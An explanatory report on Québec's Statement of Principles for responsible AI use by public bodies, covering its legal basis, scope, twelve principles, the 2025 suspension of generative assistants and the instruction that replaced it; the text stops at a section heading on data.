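# Québec's Statement of Principles for Responsible AI Use by Public Bodies

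## What the Statement is, whom it binds and whether it is still in force

The *Énoncé de principes pour une utilisation responsable de l'intelligence artificielle par les organismes publics* (the Statement) is a set of twelve principles that public bodies in Québec, Canada, must apply whenever they use artificial intelligence. It binds ministries, school systems, universities, health institutions and many agencies. The principles range from respect for the law to digital sovereignty, which means keeping control of models, data and hosting and depending less on foreign suppliers.

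The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique wrote the Statement. The ministry opened on 1 January 2022, according to CNW's *Le ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique verra le jour*. Its founding act, issued by Publications du Québec, gave the new minister the functions in digital transformation, information security and government data that had belonged to the president of the Conseil du trésor, the cabinet committee in charge of public spending and administration. The act also made the ministry's deputy minister the government's chief information officer. The Statement appeared midway through the province's 2021 to 2026 strategy for bringing AI into public administration.

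Éric Caire, then the minister, adopted the first edition by ministerial order on 27 June 2024. That order, *Arrêté numéro 2024-02 du ministre de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2024), has ten principles in its annex. Gilles Bélanger became minister on 28 February 2025, according to CNW's *AJUSTEMENT AU CONSEIL DES MINISTRES* (2025), and signed a second order on 3 December 2025. The second order, *Arrêté numéro 2025-02 du ministre de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2025), only replaces the annex of the first. The 2024 order is therefore still the legal instrument, and the text to apply is the 2025 edition, which has twelve principles. Neither order contains a transition period, so systems already in service in December 2025 had no grace period.

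### Where the obligation comes from

The Statement's legal basis is Québec's information resources act (chapter G-1.03), which governs how public bodies manage their technology and data. Article 21 allows the minister to set standards and to determine "orientations" on the principles or practices that public bodies apply in managing information resources. Caire and Bélanger both used the power to determine orientations.

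An orientation needs only the minister's signature, whereas a directive under article 20 needs the government's approval and then binds public bodies. Article 21 of the Éditeur officiel du Québec's *Loi sur la gouvernance et la gestion des ressources informationnelles* (2022), the official text as of June 2022, does not explicitly oblige anyone to follow an orientation. A reader with only that version could reasonably conclude that the Statement is advice.

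That conclusion has been wrong since 6 December 2023, when an amending act, the *Loi modifiant la Loi sur la gouvernance et la gestion des ressources*, in the Gazette officielle du Québec (2024), came into force and added article 5.1. A public body now "must apply" the orientations, strategies, policies, standards, directives, rules and application instructions made under the act. Caire signed the first order about half a year later, so public bodies have had to apply the Statement since its first day.

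Article 5.1 also makes the head of the body responsible for the obligation. The head is the body's highest administrative authority, such as a deputy minister, president or director general. In school service centres, colleges and universities, the board of directors is responsible. The head must take steps to inform staff of the obligation and see that they respect it, and cannot leave this to the IT department.

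Article 7 provides for two other kinds of document. The chief information officer issues application instructions, which are written instructions on carrying out activities, fulfilling responsibilities or applying measures, and public bodies must comply with them. The officer also proposes guides and practices to support public bodies. Guides are not in the list in article 5.1, and nothing else in the act makes them compulsory.

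| Instrument | Who issues it | Basis in the act | What "must" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Statement, by ministerial order | The minister | Articles 21 and 5.1 | The body must apply the principles, by means in proportion to the risks and benefits |
| Application instruction | The chief information officer | Articles 7 and 5.1 | The body must do what the instruction prescribes |
| Guide | The chief information officer | Article 7 | No obligation; the body may follow it or find another way |

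The order and the instruction are both binding and differ mostly in how much discretion they leave public bodies. The act has no general rule for conflicts between them, though it does have a narrower rule that an information security instruction from the centre prevails over one from the official responsible for a particular group of bodies. An instruction is best read as filling in an orientation, without the power to cancel it, because the official who issues the instruction is the minister's deputy.

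The Statement uses "must" for duties of different strength. Public bodies must take measures to check that their systems are reliable, which is a plain duty, but they must "tend" to reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers, which is a duty to make an effort. Each principle is followed by an illustration of how a body can justify its compliance. These illustrations almost always use "can", so a body that proves its compliance in another way does not breach the Statement. The introduction also allows "necessary adaptations" in applying the principles, and a small school service centre will be able to rely on this wording more than a ministry can.

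The act, as amended in 2023, contains no fine and creates no offence for ignoring an orientation. The possible consequences of a ministerial verification are administrative: corrective measures, a recommendation to suspend or stop a project, or the loss of some or all of the body's funding. A citizen harmed by a badly run system cannot complain under the act that a public body ignored the Statement, and would have to rely on other law, such as the privacy act or the human rights charter.

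### Who is a public body

The Statement applies to the bodies described in article 2 of the information resources act. The article identifies them by category and, in several places, by reference to annexes of the financial administration act, so checking whether an obscure agency is covered may require consulting both acts.

| Kind of organisation | Does the Statement bind it? |
|---|---|
| Ministries | Yes |
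| Agencies in annexes 1 and 2 of the financial administration act, the provincial police (Sûreté du Québec), the pension agency Retraite Québec, the workplace standards and safety commission | Yes |
| School service centres and school boards | Yes |
| Cégeps (public colleges) | Yes |
| Universities in paragraphs 1 to 11 of article 1 of the act on university-level institutions | Yes, with a question over research |
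| Public health institutions, the health insurance board, the blood agency Héma-Québec, the public health institute and several other health bodies | Yes |
| Municipalities | No, unless the government designates one |
| State enterprises such as Hydro-Québec | No; each adopts its own policy |
| The National Assembly and the officers it appoints | Only as far as another law provides |

The health entry follows the June 2022 wording of article 2. A new agency, Santé Québec, has run the public health network since December 2024, so a hospital should check the article's current text. Under article 5, the government may exempt a body or a category of bodies from all or part of the act. A body that believes it is exempt should be able to produce the government's decision exempting it.

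Article 2 does not list municipalities. It could cover them only under its last item, which includes other bodies that the government designates. A city that uses an AI system to process residents' personal information must still comply with the province's access and privacy act, which has its own scope, but it is not required to follow the twelve principles.

State enterprises have separate rules. Article 4 covers the bodies listed in annex 3 of the financial administration act, including the electricity utility Hydro-Québec, the pension fund manager Caisse de dépôt et placement du Québec and the construction commission. Under article 17, each must adopt a policy on information resources that takes account of the act's objectives, and must publish it within 30 days. Investissement Québec (2026), the state's investment arm, has such a policy, and its opening lines refer to that duty. The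 duty in article 5.1 falls only on public bodies, so no orientation under article 21 applies directly to these enterprises. The 2023 amendments allow the government to extend information security rules to a state enterprise, which would cover a security instruction on AI tools but not the Statement as a whole.

It is hardest to determine whether the Statement applies to university research. Article 16.3 defines an information resources project as a set of actions leading to the development, acquisition, evolution or replacement of an information asset or service. It excludes technological research and development done as part of teaching or research work in a university, under a professor, researcher, student or research professional. This clearly exempts a laboratory's experimental model from the act's rules on authorising and reporting projects. It is less clear whether the model is also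 exempt from the Statement, which applies to a public body's *use of AI systems* whether or not there is a project. The purpose of the exclusion suggests that it is, but the wording doesn't quite establish this.

The exclusion does not apply when a university buys a chatbot to answer applicants, because the university is then managing its own services. The exclusion also covers only universities, so a cégep doing applied AI research cannot use it.

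### What counts as using AI

The Statement uses the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition of an AI system. Under this definition, an AI system is an automated system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, infers from the inputs it receives how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments. Systems vary in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment. The Statement also adopts any later changes to the definition, so an OECD revision would change the scope of Québec's rules without a new order from the minister.

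This definition is broad. It covers generative AI, which produces text, sound, images or video, as well as models that rank files for audit or predict emergency room traffic. Whether a system is covered depends on whether it "infers", so a spreadsheet formula that multiplies two cells is excluded. Older decision software built from hand-written rules is harder to classify, and the Statement has no list of examples to help. A public body in doubt loses little by treating such software as covered, because the effort required is proportionate to the risk.

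There is no exemption for pilots, for free tools or for systems that only staff see. The principles apply in every phase of a system's life:

- planning and design;
- collecting and processing data;
- building a model, or adapting an existing one to a particular task;
- testing, evaluation, verification and validation;
- release for use;
- operation and monitoring;
- retirement.

The principles apply to choices about data and design made before an AI system launches, so a compliance file that begins on launch day is incomplete. They also apply in every sector of public administration, whatever the activity or the data. The Statement always applies, though proportionality changes how much a body has to do.

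According to the Gazette officielle du Québec's text of the 2025 edition, each public body is responsible for ensuring that its partners, suppliers and service providers respect the principles at every stage. The act does not bind private firms, so a supplier is obliged to follow the principles only if its contract requires it. If a vendor will not explain how its product reaches a result or where it stores data, the public body will lack proof that it has met its responsibility, so it is better to find this out before signing.

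### After the dismantling of the ministry

The Parti Québécois formed a new government after Québec's general election of 5 October 2026. On 21 October the premier, Paul St-Pierre Plamondon, made Anne Nguyen minister delegate for artificial intelligence and digital matters, as CIME reported in *Anne Nguyen hérite de 2 ministères* (2026). The official cabinet list, Gouvernement du Québec's *Conseil des ministres*, lists Alain Therrien as president of the Conseil du trésor and minister responsible for government administration.

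On 2 November, Dupont (2026), in *Démantèlement du ministère en Cybersécurité*, relayed a report by the public broadcaster Radio-Canada that the government was dismantling the ministry and placing its entire staff, more than 2,000 people, under Therrien. The same day, 95.7 KYK's *Le Québec envoie-t-il un signal de vulnérabilité aux pirates du monde entier* (2026) added that Nguyen also comes under the Conseil's president. It also reported objections from Bélanger, who expects the change to be used to cut jobs.

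Both radio stations reported the minister's office as saying that the changes are already in effect but require an amendment to the law. A government can move staff and reporting lines by its own decision, but only the National Assembly can amend the information resources act, which contains the powers behind the Statement. Article 21 of the act gives those powers to the minister of cybersecurity and digital affairs, article 48 makes that minister responsible for the act, and article 6 makes the ministry's deputy minister the chief information officer.

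In the meantime, the cabinet can reassign a minister's functions by decree under Québec's Executive Power Act. Neither station mentioned such a decree or named a bill. Therrien therefore has the staff, but whether he can also sign a new order on AI depends on a decree, and anyone who needs certainty could ask for it.

The orders themselves still stand, as far as the public record goes. Neither report mentions a repeal, and moving civil servants does not repeal an order. An order also stays in force after the minister who signed it leaves office, as Caire's did until Bélanger amended it. The duty in article 5.1 applies to orientations made under the act, whichever ministry employs the people who drafted them. When the legislature first passed the information resources act in 2011, article 45 kept earlier Conseil du trésor decisions on information resources in force until they were replaced,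 where they were compatible with the new law. A bill returning the powers to the Conseil would normally contain a similar clause, so its transitional provisions are the first thing to read when it appears.

The Statement is more vulnerable to a change of mind in government than to the reorganisation. Adopting it and rewriting it each took one minister's signature, with no vote or cabinet approval, and whoever lawfully holds the power under article 21 can withdraw it just as easily. The Parti Québécois also campaigned on creating a new body, Cyberdéfense Québec, for which Hackfest Communication's *Élection québécoise 2026* found no budget or timetable. If it is created, some of the ministry's security work could move a second time.

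For now, a public body should keep applying the 2025 edition and the application instructions it already has. If it receives a new instruction, it should check in what capacity the signatory acted, because the act ties the post of chief information officer to the deputy minister of a ministry that the government is dismantling.

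## The twelve principles and the proof each one asks for

The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique's *Énoncé de principes pour une utilisation responsable de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) has one page for each of its twelve principles, with the duty at the top and the illustration below. A compliance file built around the ten earlier principles needs updating.

### How to read a duty and its illustration

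Because the illustrations are only suggestions, a cégep could use a practical exercise instead of a course certificate to show that its staff are competent. The duty does not change, so whoever reviews the file has to check whether the exercise proves the same thing.

Two illustrations use the firmer word "must". The one for responsibility suggests a governance framework, which "must" also provide for documenting and following up the system's decisions. The one for sovereignty uses "must" about where to host data. A body that chose a different form of proof could argue that these requirements never applied to it, but relying on that argument would be unwise because both requirements follow closely from the duties they illustrate.

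All twelve principles apply even to low-risk tools, but the measures needed to meet them are proportionate to the risk. A page of notes might be enough for a tool that suggests titles for internal memos, while a model that ranks child protection files would need serious testing and close supervision.

The Statement has no risk tiers, thresholds or list of high-risk uses. Two bodies could buy the same product, choose different levels of proof and both have a defensible reading of the text. The reference to benefits is also unclear, because large expected benefits might justify either spending more on safeguards or tolerating more risk. The introduction adds only that the use of AI must be "measured, balanced and justified".

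Article 63.5 of Québec's access and privacy act (chapter A-2.1) provides a better standard. It also requires proportionality, but it lists what to weigh: the sensitivity of the personal information, the purpose of its use, its quantity, its distribution and its storage medium (Éditeur officiel du Québec, *Accès aux documents des organismes publics*, current to 30 November 2024). A public body could use those factors in its AI file and add how badly an error would hurt someone and how easily staff could reverse it.

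There is a good case for wording this general, because one text has to serve a hospital, a small college and the tax agency. Thresholds written for today's systems would soon be out of date, and the chief information officer can put technical detail into application instructions without a new ministerial order. But whoever judges compliance has no fixed benchmark and must assess the public body's own reasoning, and has little to assess if the body never wrote it down.

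### The principles in order

| Principle | Duty | Evidence the Statement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Respect for persons and the rule of law | Respect the law, rights and freedoms, and the values of Québec's public administration; ensure the lawful collection, use and disclosure of training and other input data | Structured risk management covering ethical and legal non-compliance; a privacy impact assessment where the privacy act requires one |
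| 2. Inclusion and equity | Aim to meet the population's needs; promote diversity and inclusion; minimise risks and inconvenience; avoid causing a digital divide; support staff whose jobs change | Measures that make the system accessible to different groups; a role in its design for people representing those the digital divide affects |
| 3. Reliability and robustness | Check reliability and robustness; have controls that keep the system stable in unforeseen situations; use accurate data without harmful bias | Regular validation of input data; tests of the system's behaviour before deployment |
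| 4. Security | Meet information security obligations; limit risks and protect the information | A written opinion from the person responsible for information security; a demonstration that the measures suit the risks; documented compliance with the chief information officer's minimum measures |
| 5. Efficiency, effectiveness and relevance | Offer simple, integrated, good-quality services; manage resources well; fit real needs | A business case showing that AI is essential to the problem or opportunity, or that it improves a process |
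| 6. Sustainability | Use AI as part of the pursuit of sustainable development | An environmental impact assessment, with explicit evidence that the body considered it when choosing the technology |
| 7. Transparency | Clearly inform citizens and businesses of the use of AI | A visual notice on digital services that use AI and on government communications with AI-generated content |
| 8. Explainability | Give citizens and businesses a clear explanation of decisions, predictions or actions that concern them | A demonstrated ability to explain the system's decisions, for example by describing how different inputs would lead to the desired result |
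| 9. Responsibility | Remain entirely responsible for the system's decisions, actions and impacts; have adequate governance and traceable accountability | A governance framework that names roles and people and provides for documenting and following up decisions |
| 10. Competence | Make staff aware of good practices and issues; develop their digital skills | Proof that staff took suitable training, such as a course on generative AI before its arrival in office software |
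| 11. Autonomy and human supervision | Keep a human active in supervision and decisions; have ways to validate, intervene or stop the system | Validation before certain critical actions; emergency stops; real-time monitoring |
| 12. Digital sovereignty | Tend to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers; keep as much control as possible over models, data and hosting | Priority for state-controlled data centres, depending on the context, or a justification for not using them |

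Several less prominent principles changed between the editions. For principle 1, the 2024 text in the Gazette officielle du Québec suggested a table matching each legal requirement with the action taken, while the 2025 edition suggests a risk management process. The table is still acceptable proof, and it makes a missing requirement easy to spot.

Principle 1's sentence on data closely resembles one in the Government of Canada's *Guiding principles for the use of AI in government*, which covers "applicable privacy and intellectual property rights". Québec's sentence mentions only privacy. Public bodies must still respect copyright, because the principle requires respect for the law as a whole, but a body working from the Statement alone could easily forget to ask a supplier about it.

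Testing is a new example of proof under principle 3, where the 2024 edition explained why good training data matters but gave no example. Under principle 4, the minimum security measures set by the chief information officer are also new, and they connect the Statement to the application instructions. Some illustrations now refer to the body's "system" instead of its "project", which suits a duty that continues after the project ends.

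The 2025 edition also encourages bodies to prefer specialised AI systems where these are available and economically reasonable, the need and data are specific to a field, and the work demands very high precision. Its example is a programming assistant built on a specialised generative model instead of a general language model. The business case under the same principle is easier to satisfy than it first appears, because AI need not be "essential" if it improves a process, and almost any proposal will include that claim. A comparison with a non-AI solution would be more persuasive.

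The duty under sustainability is a single sentence that sets no measure of electricity, water or emissions, and no limit on them. A public body can say that almost any project pursues sustainable development, so the environmental assessment in the illustration is the only part of this principle that a reviewer can readily check. A body that rents a commercial model will often need its supplier's figures to write that assessment. Under the competence principle, it is important for design teams to have leading-edge expertise, but the suggested proof covers only awareness training for staff.

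### Fairness falls under two principles

The text of the second principle is mostly about access, though its title includes "equity". It aims to prevent a digital divide, and its illustration links that divide to AI replacing services that people could once use offline. The duty and the illustration are the same in both editions.

Bias instead appears under reliability, which requires data to be accurate and free of biases that could carry risks, cause harm or reinforce discrimination. This treats unfairness as a defect in the data, but accurate data can still produce unfair results. Nantel, Poisson and colleagues (2026), in *Encadrer l’usage de l’IA dans les services publics*, a brief from the Québec research network Obvia, give the example of justice data in which one group is over-represented because of racial profiling by police. A system trained on that data may target the group further.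 They also note that some researchers count unequal representation in data as a fourth level of the digital divide, after unequal access, skills and benefits. On that view, the two principles deal with the same problem, and a public body should assess them together.

The law firm BLG (2024) compared the first edition with the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 set of ethical principles for AI that lists equity and inclusion separately. The Statement puts them under one heading, and the example there does not describe anything that would show whether a system treats groups differently.

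A simple test is to compare how often a model wrongly flags people in different groups. Suppose a model selects benefit files for audit. Among people who filled in their forms correctly, it flags 80 of 800 in one group and 160 of 800 in another. Those in the second group are twice as likely to face a needless audit, 20% against 10%, even if every record in the database is accurate.

A reviewer could also compare the share of each group that the model flags, or how many of the flagged files contain errors. If the true error rate differs between the groups, an imperfect model generally cannot make all these measures equal across them. This is a fair reason for the Statement not to impose one measure on every public body, but a weaker reason for not asking each body to choose a measure and report the result.

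Two other rules partly fill the gap. Principle 1 requires respect for the human rights charter, so a discriminatory result can breach the Statement even when the data passes every quality check. The Gouvernement du Québec's guide to automated decisions, *Décision fondée exclusivement sur un traitement automatisé de renseignements personnels*, recommends an algorithmic impact analysis to avoid bias. *Transparence et vie privée* (2026), from the province's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, recommends making that analysis mandatory, alongside the privacy impact assessment, whenever an AI system is meant to make automated decisions about people.

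A public body also needs more than a telephone number to prove that it provides digital access. Nantel and colleagues argue that an offline alternative is inclusive only if people can use it on comparable terms. If the paper form takes three months and the online form takes a week, the body is giving people who use paper a worse service.

### Transparency, explainability and the privacy act

The transparency duty became narrower in 2025. Public bodies previously had to inform people of the nature and scope of AI systems and when they were used. Now they only have to inform people of their use. A short label such as "This service uses AI" might have fallen short of the 2024 wording, but it probably satisfies the new one. But the illustration now covers government communications with AI-generated content as well as digital services. A voice assistant would need a spoken notice, because callers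 can't see a visual one.

The explainability principle carries the same duty as before, which covers predictions and actions as well as decisions, and businesses as well as citizens. In the illustration, the suggested explanation describes how a change in the inputs would lead to the result a person wanted. For example, an applicant might learn that the system would have approved a grant if their declared income had been $2,000 lower. Such an explanation is easy to understand, but it can leave out other factors that mattered, and it is of little help if the decisive input was the applicant's age, which they can't change.

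According to the illustration in the new passage on open models, an open model allows the people concerned to verify the criteria behind a recommendation. That is true of a published scoring formula, but a large neural network's published parameters are billions of numbers and contain no readable list of criteria. The Statement does not define "open", so a body that relies on this illustration should still show that it can explain an actual decision.

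Article 65.2 of the privacy act also gives people a right to an explanation when a public body uses their personal information to make a decision based exclusively on automated processing. The Gouvernement du Québec guide, which dates the rule from 22 September 2023, lists four conditions that must all be met: there is a decision about an individual, it will affect that person, it relies on personal information, and the processing is exclusively automated.

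The guide's test for the last question is whether a human intervention had any real effect. A decision would therefore still fall under article 65.2 if an employee approved every result without looking at the file, but not if the employee actually weighed the file, even if an AI score influenced the outcome.

| | Article 65.2 of the privacy act | Principles 7 and 8 of the Statement |
|---|---|---|
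| Who must receive the information | The individual concerned | Citizens and businesses |
| What triggers the duty | An exclusively automated decision using personal information | Use of an AI system; for explanations, a decision, prediction or action concerning them |
| Notice | At the latest when the body announces the decision | No timing given |
| Explanation | On request: the information used, the reasons, and the main factors and parameters | Clear and unambiguous, with no mention of a request |
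| Human review | A chance to present observations to an employee who can review the decision | None for the individual |

The Statement therefore adds most where a human makes the final decision or where a business is affected. If a college uses a model to rank scholarship applications and an officer chooses among them, article 65.2 does not apply, but the college still has to disclose its use of AI and be able to explain the ranking. The Statement does not give the unsuccessful student a right to have the decision reviewed. Software that automatically refuses an application without using AI can fall under article 65.2 but not under the Statement.

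A small AI label may not satisfy another notice rule in the privacy act. Under article 65.0.1, a body that collects personal information with technology that can identify, locate or profile someone must first tell that person about the technology and explain how to activate those functions.

The Statement also paraphrases the privacy impact assessment requirement loosely. Its first illustration refers to AI projects that involve the "collection, use and communication or retention" of personal information, which could suggest that several of these must occur together. Under article 63.5, any one of them is enough to require an assessment, as is destruction, so a compliance officer should follow the act's wording. The article covers projects to acquire, develop or overhaul an information system or an electronic service, and the body must consult its access and privacy committee from the start.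 Health bodies must also check the separate act on health and social services information.

### Responsibility and human supervision

In 2024, the principle of responsibility required control measures and adequate governance, "including human supervision or validation". The 2025 edition made human supervision a separate principle and strengthened the principle of responsibility. Public bodies are now "entirely responsible" for the decisions, actions and impacts of their AI systems, even when the systems operate autonomously.

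A public body therefore cannot answer a complaint by blaming its supplier or the software, though it may still recover its losses from the supplier if the contract allows. The phrase does not change the law of civil liability.

Under Principle 11, a public body must make sure that a human keeps an active role in supervision and decision-making, and that the AI system follows the intentions and stays within the limits the body has set. The principle specifically mentions agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal with limited human direction. It applies to other AI systems too, but human control is more urgent when a system can send letters or change records.

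The text does not define "active role" or "critical actions". An employee cannot usefully approve hundreds of small steps an hour, so the public body has to decide in advance which ones need approval. Payments, refusals of benefits and deletions of records are obvious candidates. An emergency stop also needs a person with the authority to use it and a plan for files left half processed.

It is unclear whether a public body may still automate a decision completely. Article 65.2 of the privacy act regulates such decisions, but principle 11 requires an active human role in decision-making, which on a strict reading would rule them out. A looser reading, under which staff may supervise the process without approving every result, is more convincing because principle 11 describes mechanisms for validation, intervention "or" stopping the system, and principle 9 expressly refers to systems that operate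 autonomously. The strict reading is safer for decisions with serious consequences.

Putting a person in the process does not guarantee independent judgement, because people tend to defer to a machine's recommendation, which is known as automation bias. Nantel and colleagues cite Chinook, a tool at Canada's federal immigration department that can sort applications by risk and show officers the risk level. They report that its introduction appears to have increased refusals, particularly of study permits. A log recording that an employee approved each file would not show this effect. A record of how often employees disagree with the system, and why, would be better evidence of supervision.

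Even after the redrafting, the illustration for explainability still attributes human judgement in decisions to the "principle of responsibility", where the 2024 edition had put it. Readers who follow that reference will also need to read principle 11.

### Digital sovereignty

The last principle requires public bodies choosing an AI system to favour, "when possible", suppliers from Québec or elsewhere in Canada that offer solutions hosted in Québec. The bodies must also keep as much control as possible over models, data and the infrastructure that hosts them.

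These qualifications make the duty hard to breach outright. They also leave room for procurement law and trade agreements, which limit how far a public body can prefer local suppliers. The illustration is more demanding. It says the body must give priority to state-controlled data centres, notably when the sensitivity of the data requires it, and must justify any failure to do so. The most useful evidence is a record of the alternatives the body considered and why it rejected them.

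Nantel and colleagues explain that the American Cloud Act allows the United States government to compel companies under its jurisdiction to hand over data, even when the data is stored in Québec. A foreign supplier with a Montréal data centre may therefore satisfy a preference for local hosting and still leave the public body's data open to such demands. When personal information leaves Québec, article 70.1 of the privacy act requires the body to assess the legal regime at its destination.

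Sovereignty can conflict with other principles. For example, the most accurate specialised system may be foreign, or a Canadian system may be harder to explain. The Statement does not rank its principles, so the public body has to choose a trade-off and defend it. An open model running in a state data centre can serve both explainability and sovereignty if it performs well enough and the body has people who can maintain it.

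A public body that chose a system before December 2025 would naturally apply this principle when the contract comes up for renewal. But the duty to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers is ongoing, so a body with several years left on a contract should already be working out how it could leave.

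## Taking a generative AI system through the rules

In March 2025 the Statement first became a test of whether a project could go ahead. On 13 March the chief information officer issued an application instruction, the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique's *Suspension de l'utilisation des assistants virtuels s'appuyant sur l'intelligence artificielle générative* (2025), which halted virtual assistants based on generative AI across the public administration. Public bodies had to stop testing, integrating and deploying them, and stop buying licences, until the ministry had reported the conclusions of its own trial.

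The first phase of that trial had shown that assistants could send data outside the public body, keep personal information and produce biased results. It had also shown that practices for transparency and responsibility were still rudimentary.

There were five exceptions. A body could carry on with an assistant that was part of the ministry's trial, whose business case the chief information officer had recommended, or that the officer had individually authorised. It could also keep one already in service if its security unit had approved it and any required privacy impact assessment was complete. The fifth exception covered assistants deployed through a "structured approach" to improve services or efficiency.

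The suspension did not define a structured approach or mention the Statement. The definition came in a list of questions and answers, which the ministry first wrote on 18 March and expanded in April as the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique's *Foire aux questions* (2025). Under that definition, the body had to have shown that it applied the Statement. In particular, it had to show that it had:

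1. adequate risk management, including an assessment of organisational risks, a privacy impact assessment and measures to reduce the risks;
2. a favourable written opinion from its information security unit;
3. ways to ensure the quality of the data the system could use, such as classifying or cataloguing it;
4. a document for its information officer, the official in charge of its information resources, explaining how generative AI would improve service or efficiency;
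5. training and awareness measures for the employees concerned;
6. a declaration of the project in the ministry's survey of AI projects.

No one outside the body had to approve this evidence. A body could also satisfy all six points without telling citizens that it was using AI, although transparency was already one of the ten principles. The list was not exhaustive, so a careful body would have covered the other principles too, but nothing in the list reminded bodies to do so.

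The sixth point also varied. When a cégep's security manager requested a template on 25 March, the ministry replied by e-mail that the body had to notify its AI unit, but did not mention the survey. The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique (2025) released that e-mail under an access request and confirmed that it held no impact or risk analysis of its own AI measures. It had not documented the risks of the suspension, although it was requiring other bodies to document theirs.

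The suspension did not cover university research. The ministry reasoned that an application instruction has the same scope as the information resources act, so later instructions should also exclude such research.

### What the trial found

The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique's *Résultats et constats de la phase 2* (2025) describes a test of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, inside the ministry. Thirty people in six teams used it between 27 March and 9 July 2025. In surveys, 92% said it saved time. One team reported converting eight notebooks (files that combine code and text) in 11 hours 25 minutes instead of 63 hours 40 minutes.

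These figures are good evidence that the tool helped with some programming tasks, but they are a poor guide to its average effect. The teams measured only four cases with and without the tool, and 96% of participants viewed its introduction positively. The test also did not cover answering citizens or handling their files.

Its findings on human review are more widely useful. Every participant reported checking or changing the suggested code before using it, and 48% had only moderate trust in the tool. The ministry identified uncritical use as the main risk, especially in teams without solid checking practices, and recommended giving the tool to teams that already reviewed code regularly.

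The trial also showed a weakness in the suspension. If the ministry withdrew the tool, 88% of participants would keep using other generative tools, look for a replacement or at least try some alternatives, which the ministry acknowledged might be less secure. Yet the suspension had allowed employees to occasionally use free consumer tools, such as the web versions of ChatGPT and Copilot, if their employer permitted access. A body without an exception could therefore let its staff use a consumer chatbot but could not buy them a better protected one.

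### The instruction that replaced the suspension

The suspension ended on 5 December 2025 with application instruction IA-RI-2025-003-OP, the Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique's *Mesures applicables lors de l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (2025). The instruction supplements the 2025 edition, adopted by order two days earlier, and does not cite any result from the trial. Most of what a body had to show to be exempt from the suspension is now required of every body that uses generative AI.

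Public bodies had up to six months to phase in the measures and have had to apply all of them since 5 June 2026. The chief information officer can exempt a body from some or all of the instruction because of a particular situation, and can attach conditions. The Statement would still apply to an exempted body, because it rests on the minister's order. *Le PQ démantèle le ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (Boudreau, 2026) reported that the government is dismantling the ministry, so a body that wants an exemption should first find out who now holds the officer's powers.

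The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique's *Guide d'application des mesures applicables lors de l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (2025) turns the instruction into practical steps. One of its examples is a public body that wants to automate the handling of citizens' requests with a system that can read government data, including personal information. The guide treats the case in a few lines. Applied in full, the two documents would lead to decisions like these:

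| Stage | What the body decides | Who decides | On what document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Who may authorise a generative system | The head of the body | Governance framework |
| Use case | Which requests the system will handle, and why AI is worth using | The person or committee named in the framework | Entry in a register of use cases |
| Risk and privacy | Which risks to reduce, who will do it and by when | The designated authority | Risk analysis, privacy impact assessment and security opinion |
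| Data | Which records the system may read, and in what kind of system | Not specified; normally those responsible for data governance | Data inventory and classification |
| Training | What staff must learn before they use the system | Not specified | Training programme and proof of attendance |
| Release | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | The person with authority to permit the system | Documented approval, with test results |
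| Operation | Whether to correct, restrict or stop the system | The unit the body makes responsible | Logs, performance checks and updated risk analysis |

### Governance and risk

The instruction requires a public body to have a governance structure that suits it and is linked to its existing data governance. A small college can give the work to an existing committee. The guide recommends involving the people responsible for security, law, privacy, ethics, human resources and finance, among others.

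The documents are less clear about who makes the final decision. The instruction refers to the body's "authorities". In the guide, the head of the body approves the framework, including who can authorise systems, but one line gives the informed choice to the "DI". The guide's list of abbreviations omits this term, which presumably means the information officer (*dirigeant de l'information*). The framework should name one person by position, or a system may turn out to have been approved by someone without the authority to do so.

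Risk management has six steps in the instruction:

1. identify all the organisational risks, including ethical, legal, security and data risks;
2. analyse their causes and consequences;
3. evaluate them and decide which to treat first;
4. choose measures to reduce them, with a person responsible and a deadline for each;
5. approve the results;
6. monitor and review the risks.

One risk in the example is that the system gives a citizen the wrong deadline for an appeal. An outdated page among its sources might cause the error, and the citizen could lose the right to appeal. The public body could remove outdated pages and have a clerk check every answer about deadlines. The service manager would be responsible for putting both measures in place before launch. The designated authority would then approve the plan, and the team would review it after the first few months.

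The guide also has six steps, but they differ from the instruction's. It starts with the body's readiness for AI, its needs and its priorities among possible projects, and its fourth step covers most of the instruction's first four. A body that follows the guide should also check its file against the instruction's list, which is the binding one. For uses that a body considers high-risk, the guide suggests adding a standard method such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk management framework.

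### A privacy assessment for every system

The instruction goes further than the privacy act by requiring a privacy impact assessment for every generative system, even one that does not seem to involve personal information. In that case, the assessment may simply confirm that the system involves no personal information.

Even a tool that rewrites public web pages needs an assessment, because employees can type anything into a generative system and the body has to find out what they are likely to enter. That assessment can be short. For the citizens' requests, the assessment has to start when the body designs the project and defines the use case, and the body must update it through testing, development and deployment. Work can continue only after the designated authority accepts the remaining privacy risk.

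### Testing before release

Each system needs a documented process for continuous improvement, and it needs reliability tests before deployment. The tests must include questions likely to produce false or biased answers and requests the system should refuse. For the citizens' service, testers could ask about a programme that doesn't exist or try to obtain a neighbour's file.

A table in the guide lists robustness tests only as recommendations during experimentation and development. But the instruction requires reliability testing until the system is retired, so a public body cannot use the table as a reason to skip it.

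The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique (2026) released a 2024 internal note about its trial of a generative chatbot meant to help people search 1,400 datasets on the Données Québec portal. Officials tested the chatbot from March to August 2024, then decided not to put it into service. It struggled with complex requests, made errors and responded slowly, and suppliers' terms restricted access to private language models.

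In August 2026, L'Écho de Laval's *L'État québécois s'active sur le front de l'IA, soutient un haut fonctionnaire* reported that Jonathan Kelly, an assistant deputy minister, described conversational tools as still at an internal stage. One use was to help call-centre employees find answers faster. A public body planning to automate citizens' requests could also start with an internal tool, since the guide recommends improving internal processes before public services. That month, Université Laval (2026) announced an agreement with the ministry to create a secure test bench for AI in government, with $2.1 million in public funding over two years.

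### Which data can go into which system

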